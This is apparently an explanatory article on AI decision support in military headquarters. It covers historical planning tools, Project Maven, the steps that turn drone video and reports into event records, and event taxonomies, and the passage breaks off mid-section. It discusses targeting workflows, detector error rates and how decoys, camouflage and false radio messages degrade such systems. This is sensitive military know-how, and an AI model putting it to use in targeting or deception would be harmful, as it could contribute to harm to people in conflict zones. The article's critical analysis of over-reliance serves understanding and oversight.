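# AI decision support in military command: structuring battlefield data, recommending options and the risk of over-reliance

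## What is AI decision support in a military headquarters?

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and gives a person assessments or recommendations, which the person can accept or reject. Armed forces are buying these systems to help staff officers, who may receive drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports faster than the staff can read them, while the commander wants a decision within minutes. The software might sort the video, estimate where an enemy column will be in an hour, or propose which unit should stop the column and how. A person always makes the decision, but much of the debate over these systems is about how much that matters when the person has little time and no independent way to check the output.

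### From reports to orders

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes the command post of a US Army brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, around the year 2000. Four or five officers, supported by a larger staff, did the core planning. They often worked in a tent that extended from the back of a truck, drawing units and arrows on acetate sheets laid over maps. The equipment has changed since then, but the order of work is still a good guide.

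Intelligence officers collect reports, judge which to believe and work out where the enemy is. The commander says what the operation should achieve. Planners then draft courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander to choose from. In the US Army, each starts as a sketch on a map with a short written statement, such as "this battalion attacks along that road to destroy that enemy unit". A headquarters typically prepares at least three and then works through each on paper, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016). The staff considers what the enemy would do in response to each move and how to answer it, and estimates losses, fuel use and timing. Officers record the results in a large table called the synchronization matrix, with time across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply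 down the side. For a division of 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons, this analysis takes three or four people two to eight hours. The commander picks an option, the staff writes the orders, units carry them out, and new reports begin to make the plan out of date.

The work is so slow that staffs examine few options and cannot easily replan once the fighting starts. Rasch and colleagues gave both problems as reasons to want software.

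Strikes on particular people or objects follow a separate routine, the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target through checking and approving it to assessing the strike. For example, a drone image might show a truck beside a warehouse. An analyst identifies the truck as a rocket launcher, others track it and check it against further intelligence and lists of protected sites, an authorised officer approves the attack, a unit carries it out, and later images show the damage. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. If that is roughly right, software that only sorts intelligence is already closely involved in targeting, even though it never proposes a strike.

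Officers also place decisions at one of three levels. Tactical decisions concern a single fight, such as which weapon to use against the launcher. Operational decisions concern a campaign across a region, such as which of several hundred possible targets to prioritize and where to send ammunition. Strategic decisions concern the war as a whole and involve questions such as how an adversary's government would respond to a new front. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that most reported uses of AI, as of September 2024, were tactical or operational, and found few details of strategic use.

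### Describing, predicting, recommending

The same paper sorts the systems by whether they describe data, extrapolate from it, or use it to prescribe an action. One product often does all three, but it is useful to distinguish these functions because they fail in different ways.

At a river crossing, for example, a description would be that eleven armoured vehicles are on the east bank, up from four yesterday, according to two drone flights. A prediction would be that they will cross tonight. A recommendation would be to destroy the bridge before eight o'clock with a particular artillery battery. An officer with access to the video can check the description by counting the vehicles, but can check the prediction only by waiting. The recommendation depends on the count, the prediction and a judgement about the bridge's value to one's own side.

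Some military predictions are much harder than others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts predicting a ballistic missile's impact point, which follows from known physics, with predicting where an enemy will move. Weather lies between the two. Forecasters have a good theory and vast numbers of measurements, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. An enemy commander supplies far less data, hides some of it and fakes some of it. Even perfect records would leave some uncertainty, just as the results of a thousand fair coin tosses don't help predict the next one. The paper also cites a review of the field which found that researchers had adequately validated few tactical or operational models other than those based on physics.

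Wording can make a description of past cases look like a prediction. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a screen that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The same data would support the more modest statement that unrest followed within some weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. With that wording, the officer can still ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

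Staffs used computers for such jobs long before anyone called the software AI. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed follows a fixed rule and always gives the same answer to the same input. Newer systems commonly use classifiers, computer vision and large language models, all of which learn from examples. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of categories, such as "tank" or "truck", usually with a score for how well it fits. Developers build it by showing it many examples that people have labelled. Computer vision applies this kind of learning to images, so that software can find the objects in a video frame, draw a box around each and follow it from frame to frame. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets it summarise, answer questions and write drafts, but it can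 also state falsehoods in the same fluent prose.

### How it differs from an autonomous weapon

A decision support system produces information but leaves any action to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Probasco and colleagues exclude software that exercises physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds or coordinating a swarm of drones, because no human uses it to make a decision.

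In practice, whether software supports an officer's decision or effectively makes it depends on whether the officer has the time and information to check its recommendations. If a system proposes 90 targets in an hour and one officer has to rule on all of them, each gets 40 seconds. That is enough time to see that the coordinates lie outside the no-strike zones on the map and that the score is high, but not to watch the video, ask who else uses the building or find out how old the report is. If the officer approves the whole list, the strikes hit the same places as they would if the software had launched the weapons itself. With four targets in the hour, the same officer would have 15 minutes for each and, with access to the sources, could use the same software to help make a real decision.

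So the category a system belongs to depends partly on staffing and tempo, which can't be determined from its code. Military writers speak of a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that this arrangement doesn't guarantee the quality of the person's involvement, and that people may approve actions without scrutinising them. The Centre for Military Studies' *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), a Danish report on whether and how Denmark should adopt such systems, raises the same worry about people whose role shrinks to formal validation. The legal difference remains, because the officer can still stop the strike by refusing to approve it.

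### Four American programmes

People tried to use machines to help commanders plan before current techniques existed, and those attempts help show which parts of the job suit a computer.

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, was a transport planning tool funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. US Transportation Command received it in 1991, when planners had to move people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. According to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), planners could edit the list of what had to move, set the available aircraft, ships and ports, run a simulation, and compare the transport they needed with what they had. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that within months DART had repaid all of the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. He was judging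 his own agency's investment, though nobody seems to doubt that the tool was useful. Its developers were still extending it at the end of 1992, and it led to other planning tools. Scheduling was also a relatively easy problem to start with, because ships have known capacities and planners don't have to account for an opponent who changes plans in response.

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, brought the opponent in. The Army funded work on it from 1996. It took over the slow middle of the planning process, after a human had chosen the basic idea. An officer entered the sketch and statement as data: typically 5 to 50 units, the usable terrain, and 2 to 20 high-level tasks. The software then

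- split each task into smaller ones by means of stored rules,
- assigned units, times and routes,
- estimated the enemy's reaction and added a counter-move,
- calculated losses and supplies, and added tasks such as refuelling where the numbers called for them.

It alternated between these steps in small increments, because changing a route alters the timing, which alters what the enemy can do. It produced a plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Kott and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that they gave up any claim to the best possible plan in exchange for speed.

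The researchers also ran a blind test for five scenarios, comparing CADET's matrices with ones officers had written by hand. A retired officer had changed no more than 2 or 3 percent of the entries in CADET's. To hide where the plans came from, the researchers made some of the manual ones look like computer output and some of CADET's look like human work, including spelling mistakes. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each rated four plans on a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical current quality. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, not counting the time spent entering the sketch, compared with roughly 16 by hand.

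The time saving is large and believable. The claim of equal quality is weaker, because a real difference of a full point could easily go undetected in thirty-six reviews whose grades varied by about two points around the average.

An Army laboratory tried CADET in 2000 as part of a larger set of tools, with eight officers in two groups of four. One group planned by hand and the other with the software, and the next day they swapped. Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity for such a small trial. The officers using the software edited only 10 to 15 percent of the computer's matrix, which the experimenters took as agreement with the rest. But the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, which was much more detailed than the ones they were used to. They may have left most of it unedited because they could not follow it, and the trial provides no way to determine which explanation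 is right.

Work on CADET ended in 2002. It influenced RAID, a later DARPA programme, and the Army and Marine Corps adopted technology from RAID.

DARPA invited proposals for Deep Green in 2007. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, explained in *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article published by the military communications association AFCEA, that humans would create the options and the software would explore where they led. One component would turn a commander's sketch and spoken words into a plan. Another, Blitzkrieg, would generate many different outcomes, including ones that nobody on the staff expected. A third, Crystal Ball, would compare those outcomes with incoming reports during the battle, discard the ones that had become improbable and prompt the staff to prepare for the rest. The first phase aimed to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and the last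 phase aimed to do so in three minutes.

DARPA left the options to people because "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", according to its solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*. The agency still intended to sponsor a few modest efforts to generate options by machine, and expected the software to start by varying options people had written. Surdu intended to hand the result to the Army. The last contract on Defense Industry Daily's list was due to finish in July 2009, and the list records no hand-over.

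Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, used AI to interpret drone video rather than to plan operations. US drones over the Middle East were recording far more video than analysts could watch, more than four million hours by 2019. Thousands of people labelled and sorted data to train computer vision models to detect objects, and by the end of 2017 military intelligence units were using the resulting models against Islamic State. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The project continued and grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that US forces use to combine data, review possible targets and plan operations. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes a version used in US Army exercises that both runs vision algorithms and carries strike requests up the chain of command for approval.

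### What language models added

CADET could not interpret ordinary prose. In the 2000 trial, officers drew their plan in one tool, using symbols with fixed meanings, and built the written statement in another, sentence by sentence, from forms the software could interpret. They asked for a single, simpler way to enter a plan. A language model offers roughly that. It accepts a patrol report or a commander's note as typed, lets an officer ask in plain English what has changed in a sector since the morning, and drafts a course of action as text. It will also attempt tasks for which nobody has written rules, whereas earlier planning software needed programmers or trained users to write rules for each kind of task.

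That flexibility makes the systems harder to test. CADET had a defined input, a defined output and a fixed place in the planning process, so nine judges with a grading sheet could begin to assess it. By 2024 Palantir and Scale AI were advertising products built on language models, and Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of something closer to an all-purpose "battle buddy". Users could identify enemy units, look up facts about the countries at war, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle, all from the same chat window. A model's skill at summarising reports is weak evidence that it plans well. Under Probasco and colleagues' definition, sending commands to a vehicle is no longer decision support, but the officer at the keyboard would have no obvious sign of having moved beyond it.

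## How does raw war-zone data become a record of events?

Before software can recommend an option, it needs a description of the situation that it can process. This is usually a collection of event records, structured entries that list what happened, where, when, to whom, and on what evidence. Turning a video or a radio call into a record takes a series of steps, and armed forces now use software in most of them because they collect more than their people can read or watch.

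Ukraine provides the best public figures. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Euromaidan Press). OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system, gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews. Its founder said it had collected 2 million hours since 2022 (The Japan Times, 2024) and estimated that it grew by five or six terabytes a day (*Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, The Star, 2024). Two million hours in under three years is at least 1,800 hours a day, so about 230 people would have to watch for eight hours a day to see everything once. The German broadcaster DW gives almost the same total for the archive that Ukraine opened to allied governments and companies in March 2026, so DW's figure may be out of date.

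Other sensors add more data. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw data a day, according to Lawfare. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Some of these figures come from people with data to offer, and a terabyte of video may show only empty fields. Still, no headquarters could have enough staff to look through it all by hand.

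In this invented example, three reports about a bridge at a village called Karsk reach a headquarters one morning. Times are in UTC, and local time is two hours ahead.

- At 08:50 a patrol sends a text message: Karsk road bridge hit at 0840, east span down, nothing can cross, two trucks burning.
- At 09:25 a drone sends video of the bridge. It shows a hole in the east span about half as wide as the road, and one burning truck.
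- At 10:05 a neighbouring brigade from an allied country reads out a summary by radio, in its own language: Karsk bridge destroyed at 1040, two trucks lost.

### Collecting the data and turning speech into text

The first step, ingest, brings the data into one system and a common format. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and many of the sensors used their manufacturers' own data formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. This is a rough estimate, and he has an interest in the comparison, but the complaint is common. NATO has a further problem because each member buys its own sensors. Defense One (2025) quotes an official who wants an open, government-owned cloud system to combine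 them, because many existing systems are proprietary and don't exchange data easily.

The software can also get the time of an event wrong. The brigade gave local time, so its 10:40 is the same moment as the patrol's 08:40. If the software reads 10:40 as UTC, the strike appears to happen 35 minutes after the brigade reported it. A rule that no event can be later than its report would catch this mistake. But if the brigade had sent its summary in the afternoon, the times would look plausible, and the headquarters might record two strikes two hours apart.

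The next step is transcription, because language models that work on text need a transcript of any audio (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*). Developers usually measure transcription by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This measure counts all words equally, so leaving "not" out of a twenty-word message gives an error rate of only 5 percent, even though it may reverse the meaning. Names are a particular problem because speech software favours words that were common in its training data. It could easily turn the village of Karsk into the Russian city of Kursk, and a translation program would then repeat the error in fluent English.

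### Finding objects in images

Computer vision software called a detector finds objects in the drone video and gives each one a label and a score. Users see a box around an object only if its score is above a threshold that developers choose. In the Maven Smart System, yellow boxes mark possible targets on live drone or satellite images, and people can confirm or correct the labels.

A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Its recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the relevant objects present that it finds. Its specificity is the share of irrelevant objects that it correctly ignores. Showing boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the software finds more real launchers but also mistakes more farm machinery for launchers.

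A detector can have high sensitivity and specificity and still produce mostly false alarms if the objects it looks for are rare. If it examines 100,000 objects, of which 1 percent are military vehicles, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95 percent, it will correctly flag about 950 vehicles and wrongly flag about 4,950 other objects.

| | Military vehicles | Other objects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
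| Software raises an alert | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Software raises no alert | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the software's 5,900 alerts are correct, a precision of about 16 percent, even though it classifies 95 percent of the objects correctly and a seller could honestly advertise that accuracy. The false alarms come from the 99,000 other objects, and reducing these alarms takes very high specificity. With 99.9 percent specificity, there would be 99 false alarms and precision would rise to 91 percent. A second detector with the same error rates would raise precision to about 78 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be if both detectors examined the same blurred image.

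Published figures for military detectors are sparse and hard to compare. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that more than half of the system's first detections, in Somalia, were wrong. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those tests are old, but newer public figures don't settle how much has changed. *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the satellite company ICEYE and its partner SATIM claim over 90 percent accuracy for vessels, aircraft and vehicles in radar images. But the companies sell the product, and the table above shows how little an accuracy figure can mean without the number of false alarms. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting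 without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives figures for speed and none for detection errors.

A good score also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Russian crews fit tanks with cages and improvised armour, so a model trained on older images may not recognise them, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. Ukraine trains the detectors in Delta, its battle management system, on millions of labelled frames from combat flights, and keeps adding new ones. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press said that the quality of battlefield data varies widely and that labelling and cleaning it is the expensive part. One added that tracking targets in thermal images at night needs separate training and tests from tracking them in daylight.

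### Extracting who, what, where and when from text

The patrol's message and the brigade's transcript now go through information extraction, which turns sentences into fields. The software finds words that signal an event, such as "hit", and assigns the event to a category from a fixed list. It then looks for details such as the time, the place and what was damaged, and works out how the people, units and equipment in the text are related. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, is building a system, PM-ADM, to do this sort of language processing around the clock on data from older command systems and open sources.

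In *CMNIE*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well software turns raw text into a record of events. They had trained annotators mark up 13,000 short passages of Chinese military news and tested extraction systems on 3,000 of them. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. The last column shows how closely pairs of human annotators agreed before experts settled their differences.

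| What the software had to find | GPT-5.1, without training on this task | Best system trained on it | Two human annotators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The words signalling an event, and its type | 39.4 | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| The details of the event, and their roles | 31.8 | 53.9 | 74.6 |
| Names and other entities, and their types | 46.5 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| Relations between entities | 24.2 | 50.2 | 72.7 |

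No single system led in every row. The trained systems included small models, so training on the task mattered more here than general ability.

These scores make extraction look somewhat worse than it is, because an answer counted as wrong if it was one word too long. When Yu and colleagues allowed up to two extra tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.1's score for event words rose from 39.4 to 58.2, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 49.4 to 71.3. GPT-5.1 is also no longer a current model. But a tired soldier's radio message would probably be harder than the test passages, which were edited news averaging about 60 tokens. The researchers also left out texts with too many events to annotate consistently.

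Some small errors in wording change the record. If the text mentions the bridging company of the 14th Engineer Brigade and the software keeps only "14th Engineer Brigade", the record shows a few thousand soldiers where there were perhaps a hundred. A relation is correct only if both its entities are correct, so one wrongly extracted name also makes every relation that includes it wrong.

Software can also fill in facts that nobody reported. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on reports for the Global Terrorism Database, where the right answer for an unreported fact is "not available". Most of the models gave that answer in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it, and otherwise made up a value. When they did answer "not available", they were wrong about half the time. At Karsk, no report names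 the attacker, so that field should stay blank. A model trained on many war reports might well enter "enemy artillery", and the finished record would not show that this was a guess.

### Linking names to places

Suppose the headquarters' database has two bridges at Karsk, one for the road and one for the railway, 400 metres apart. Entity linking means working out which of them a report is about. The software compares the name, position and surrounding words with the objects in the database, then picks a match or creates a new object. The patrol wrote "road bridge", but the brigade only said "Karsk bridge". If the software wrongly picks the railway bridge, the record takes on that bridge's coordinates and load limit.

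The software also has to work out where things are. For text, it looks up place names in a list with coordinates. For drone video, it can calculate an object's position from the drone's location, its height and the camera angle. Over flat ground, the horizontal distance to the object is *d* = *h* / tan *θ*, where *h* is the drone's height and *θ* is the camera's angle below the horizon. For a drone at 1,000 metres with the camera at 30 degrees, that distance is 1,732 metres. If the camera is actually at 29 degrees, the distance is 1,804 metres, so the software places the object 72 metres too close. At 60 degrees, the same one-degree error shifts the object by only about 24 metres. Jamming or falsifying the drone's satellite navigation adds to the error by shifting the drone's recorded position.

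Text often gives no exact position. Gu and colleagues found that expert annotators accepted a language model's suggestion for the country in 92 percent of cases but its suggestion for the location in only 40 percent. They attribute this partly to vague instructions, since "location" could mean anything from a region to a building. The experiment didn't test coordinates, so it offers at best a hint about accuracy on a battlefield map. It does point to a common source of false precision. If a message mentions only "Karsk district", software may enter the district's centre, which looks as exact on the map as a satellite fix. A record therefore needs a margin of error next to the coordinates.

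In the example, the video's calculated position is 60 metres from the road bridge and well over 300 metres from the railway bridge, so the software links the video to the road bridge.

### Merging duplicate reports

The headquarters now has three entries and has to decide whether they describe one event. If it keeps reports of the same enemy column separate, one column looks like three. It can also miss a second enemy strike on a bridge if it merges that report with the report of the first.

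Gu and colleagues asked experts to sort 500 news documents from February 2022 into sets about the same event, which gave 371 sets. The best method used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to split long digests into separate events and then compare the pieces in pairs. It reproduced 203 of the 371 sets exactly, or 55 percent, but only 105 without the splitting step. A cheaper method, which grouped documents by the mathematical similarity of their content, was right more often when it put documents together, with a precision of 0.89 against 0.65, but it missed many matches and reproduced only 66 sets. The older keyword method that the database used reproduced 12.

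A newer model would probably do better, but the number of comparisons is also a problem. Comparing every document with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 125,000 for 500 documents and 50 million for 10,000. A large headquarters therefore has to narrow down the pairs first, for example by time and place. If an earlier mistake in the coordinates makes this filter separate two documents about the same event, they are never compared, and the event can be recorded twice.

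### Grading the sources

Not every report deserves the same trust. NATO intelligence staffs grade the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
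| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Sources and their reports are graded separately because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and an unreliable one is sometimes right. F and 6 mean "unknown", not "worst", so software that converts the letters A to F into the numbers one to six will rank a new source below one known to be unreliable.

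A detector's score of 0.81 for "damaged bridge" means an 81 percent chance that the bridge is damaged only if somebody has checked that detections with that score are right about 81 percent of the time in similar conditions. The score also can't replace the number on NATO's scale, because it comes from the same image as the claim and so can't confirm it.

### The finished record

With the links and grades in place, the three reports become one record.

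| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What | Strike damage to a bridge | All three reports |
| Which object | Karsk road bridge | Patrol's wording, position from video |
| Where | Bridge's coordinates on file | Video position 60 metres away |
| When | About 08:40 UTC | Patrol; brigade gives the same time |
| Damage | Hole in east span, about half the road's width | Video at 09:25 |
| Can vehicles cross? | Disputed | Patrol says no; video suggests one lane may be open |
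| To whom | One truck burning, a second reported; owner unknown | Video; patrol |
| Attacker | Unknown | None |
| Grade for the damage | B1 | Patrol usually reliable; video confirms |
| Grade for "nothing can cross" | B4 | Patrol usually reliable; video casts doubt |
| Last observed | 09:25 UTC | Video |

The grades apply to individual claims. A single B1 for the whole record would wrongly suggest that somebody had confirmed the bridge's closure.

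The brigade's summary adds almost nothing, because its author had copied the patrol's message and converted the time. If the software misses this, two of its three sources seem to agree that the bridge is gone. Suppose the staff starts with even odds that the bridge is closed. Suppose also that a message like the patrol's is three times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open, while video like the drone's is half as likely. The odds are then 1 × 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, which is a 60 percent chance that the bridge is closed. Counting the brigade as a separate source multiplies the odds by three again, to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, even though nobody else had looked at the bridge.

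People can often spot a copy by its wording, but translation removes that clue, and so does a language model that rewrites each report as a summary. Staff then have to rely on provenance, the trail from a record back to its sources, with their dates. In this case it should include the patrol's original message, the relevant video frames and a note that the brigade relied on the patrol. It should also identify the software version that extracted each field, so that staff can find every affected record if somebody later discovers a fault. If the brigade never said where its information came from, the software can't confirm the link, though the matching time and the same two trucks are good reasons to suspect one.

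The record goes into a database organised by an ontology, a data model that defines kinds of objects and events and the links allowed between them. Here the bridge is an object, the strike is an event, and a "damaged" link joins them. A planner can then search for every damaged bridge on a route without knowing how each report was worded. *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025) describes how Ukraine's Delta system combines intelligence into a shared, nearly real-time picture for commanders. US imagery intelligence was slower to organise its data. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) says that analysts' skills advanced without a matching effort to build a data ontology across the organisation.

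The shared picture can hide disagreement between sources, because most users see only a red bridge symbol on a map and never open the table. If the symbol has just two states, open and closed, a person or a program has to choose between the patrol's report and the video before the map can display the bridge. A good system would also let the symbol show "disputed".

### How errors compound

Suppose the software processes each record in five steps, such as transcription, extraction, linking, geolocation and merging, and gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 77 percent of the records (0.95⁵) would have no errors. At 80 percent accuracy per step, only about a third would have none.

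Real errors are not independent. If the same 5 percent of records went wrong at every step, 95 percent would be fully correct, compared with 75 percent if no record went wrong twice. The actual figure lies between the two. Errors that cluster in the same records affect fewer of them but are harder to detect. If the software links a report to the wrong bridge, the name, coordinates and map symbol will all match one another, so a check for internal consistency will miss the error.

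Many mistakes are harmless, and people correct others. The F1 scores above also can't be multiplied together, since they don't measure the share of correct records. But later steps can make an error look more credible. A former Maven official told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time, according to CSIS. If the detector regularly mistakes one kind of farm trailer for a launcher, the language model may find a convincing but false pattern of launchers appearing every harvest.

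### Deception, gaps and old records

These error rates apply only if the enemy isn't trying to cause errors. Camouflage lowers recall and decoys lower precision, by amounts that tests on ordinary images can't predict. If an army hides 50 launchers among 200 decoys and the detector can't tell them apart, its precision can't exceed 20 percent. Using several sensors helps only if they measure different things. A painted wooden launcher may fool two cameras but not a thermal sensor that detects engine heat, unless the enemy puts a heater inside. False radio messages can fool text systems in the same way, particularly if several units repeat them.

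The Atlantic Council warns that as military AI systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from system failure. If detections in a sector suddenly drop by half, the enemy may have left, somebody may be jamming the drones, or a software update may have broken the detector. The Council also warns that flooding these systems with noisy data can make commanders less certain of what is happening on the battlefield.

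Gaps in the data are easy to misread, because an empty area on the map can mean either that a drone searched it and found nothing or that no drone went there. The difference matters most near strong enemy air defences and jammers, which keep drones away from places where the enemy is likely to be. A well-designed system would record searches that found nothing and show users when each area was last searched.

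Records also go out of date at very different speeds. If half of the remaining parked launchers move each hour, only one in eight will still be there after three hours. A bridge may stay broken for weeks, and a building may serve the same purpose for years before its use changes. If engineers repair the Karsk bridge overnight and nobody reports it, the database will still list it as damaged a month later, with no sign that the entry is old. Somebody may then copy the entry into a new target list or route plan and give it today's date, so the record has to keep the time of the last observation separate from the time of the last edit.

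Keeping records current is dull work that gets little attention. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, found that research on defence data covers subjects such as cybersecurity and decision support but overlooks how forces should collect, curate and give access to battlefield data. Each record needs someone responsible for it and a date by which it must be rechecked. The outdated record in the case of the school at Minab, Iran, suggests that fixed sites need this as much as launchers do.

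## Who sets the event categories, and can a model build them?

The Karsk record could list "strike damage to a bridge" only because someone had added that category to the database before the reports came in. An event taxonomy is a set of such categories, usually with broad ones at the top and narrower ones below. It determines what a planner can later search for and count. If the taxonomy has a category for strikes on bridges but none for bridges that collapse under an overloaded truck, software will probably file a collapse as a strike.

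In the older approach to setting event categories, experts write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases. Software then applies the codebook to the reports. In the newer approach, a model reads a sample of reports and proposes the categories.

Armed forces publish few of their event categories, so most of the examples below are civilian schemes that political scientists built to study wars and protests through news reports. These schemes were not designed for choosing targets, but they have published rules and test results.

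The public military standards mainly cover symbols and data exchange. NATO's APP-6 and the American MIL-STD-2525 define map symbols. The frame around each symbol shows whose unit it is, with blue for friendly, red for hostile, green for neutral and yellow for unknown. Both standards also have separate codes for "suspect" and "assumed friend". The JC3IEDM data model lets different countries' command systems exchange records, and it separates planned tasks from events that happen. These standards define what each symbol or code means, but staff still have to decide which one fits an ambiguous report.

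### Codebooks written by people

CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) dates from the early 2000s. It has 20 broad categories, such as "protest", and more than 200 narrower ones. According to *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016), a list of verb phrases defines each category, and software looks for those phrases in news reports. This makes the coding easy to repeat, but the software misses any wording that isn't listed.

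PLOVER, a simpler successor, came out in 2018. Published descriptions differ on whether it has 16 or 18 main types. *COfEE* (2021), a comparison of event schemes, notes that too many subtypes make it harder to choose among them. PLOVER moves some of the detail into a separate "mode" field. *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (2023) describes this field as marking an event as historical, future, hypothetical or negated. POLECAT, a large current dataset, uses PLOVER, and POLECAT's software no longer needs phrase dictionaries.

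*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three levels. The top level separates cooperation from conflict, the middle level splits each into words and deeds, and the bottom level has 15 categories. The table shows part of this hierarchy.

| What the report describes | Bottom level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner announces a hunger strike against abuses by security forces | Threaten | Verbal conflict | Conflict |
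| He holds the hunger strike | Protest | Material conflict | Conflict |
| He ends it after negotiations | Yield | Material cooperation | Cooperation |
| A government promises aid | Agree | Verbal cooperation | Cooperation |
| It sends the aid | Aid | Material cooperation | Cooperation |
| It sends peacekeepers to help | Aid, not Mobilize | Material cooperation | Cooperation |

The first three rows share the words "hunger strike" but fall into three categories, one of them on the opposite side of the top-level split. A headquarters has the same problem with "withdraw". A unit that has threatened to withdraw, one that has withdrawn and one that has called off its withdrawal are in very different situations.

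ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) instead uses only six main types and a lot of human labour. The types are battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments. About 200 specialists code events from regions and languages they know, and each event then goes through three rounds of review. *LEMONADE* (2025) reports that ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 random events against the codebook and found 5 with the wrong type, 12 with the wrong location and 32 with missing entities. The 0.4 percent error rate for event types is low, though ACLED was checking its own work. The check only tested whether coders had applied the six types correctly, so it does not show whether six is the right number.

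### Categories proposed by a model

The best-documented method for building a taxonomy with a language model is TnT-LLM, which Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), most of them at Microsoft, describe in *TnT-LLM*. It works as follows:

1. The model shortens each text in a sample to about 20 words. The instruction explains what the taxonomy is for, so a summary for supply officers could keep the state of a road that one for intelligence officers would leave out.
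2. The model reads a batch of 200 summaries and writes a first list of categories, each with a name and a short description.
3. It reads further batches. For each one it judges how well the list fits, notes problems and changes the list, for example by merging two categories that overlap or splitting one that is too broad.
4. A last instruction has the model check the finished list. Repeating the process inside one category produces a lower level.
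5. The model labels a larger sample of texts, with "Other" as an option for anything that doesn't fit.
6. Developers train a small, cheap classifier on those labels and use it for everything else.

An older method clusters the texts first and then names the groups. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A language model names each group from a sample of its texts. Wan and colleagues found that clustering identified topics about as well as the weaker version of TnT-LLM but was poor at identifying what users wanted to do. In a war, clustering might group a convoy delivering shells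 with one evacuating the wounded, because both reports mention trucks, roads and a brigade.

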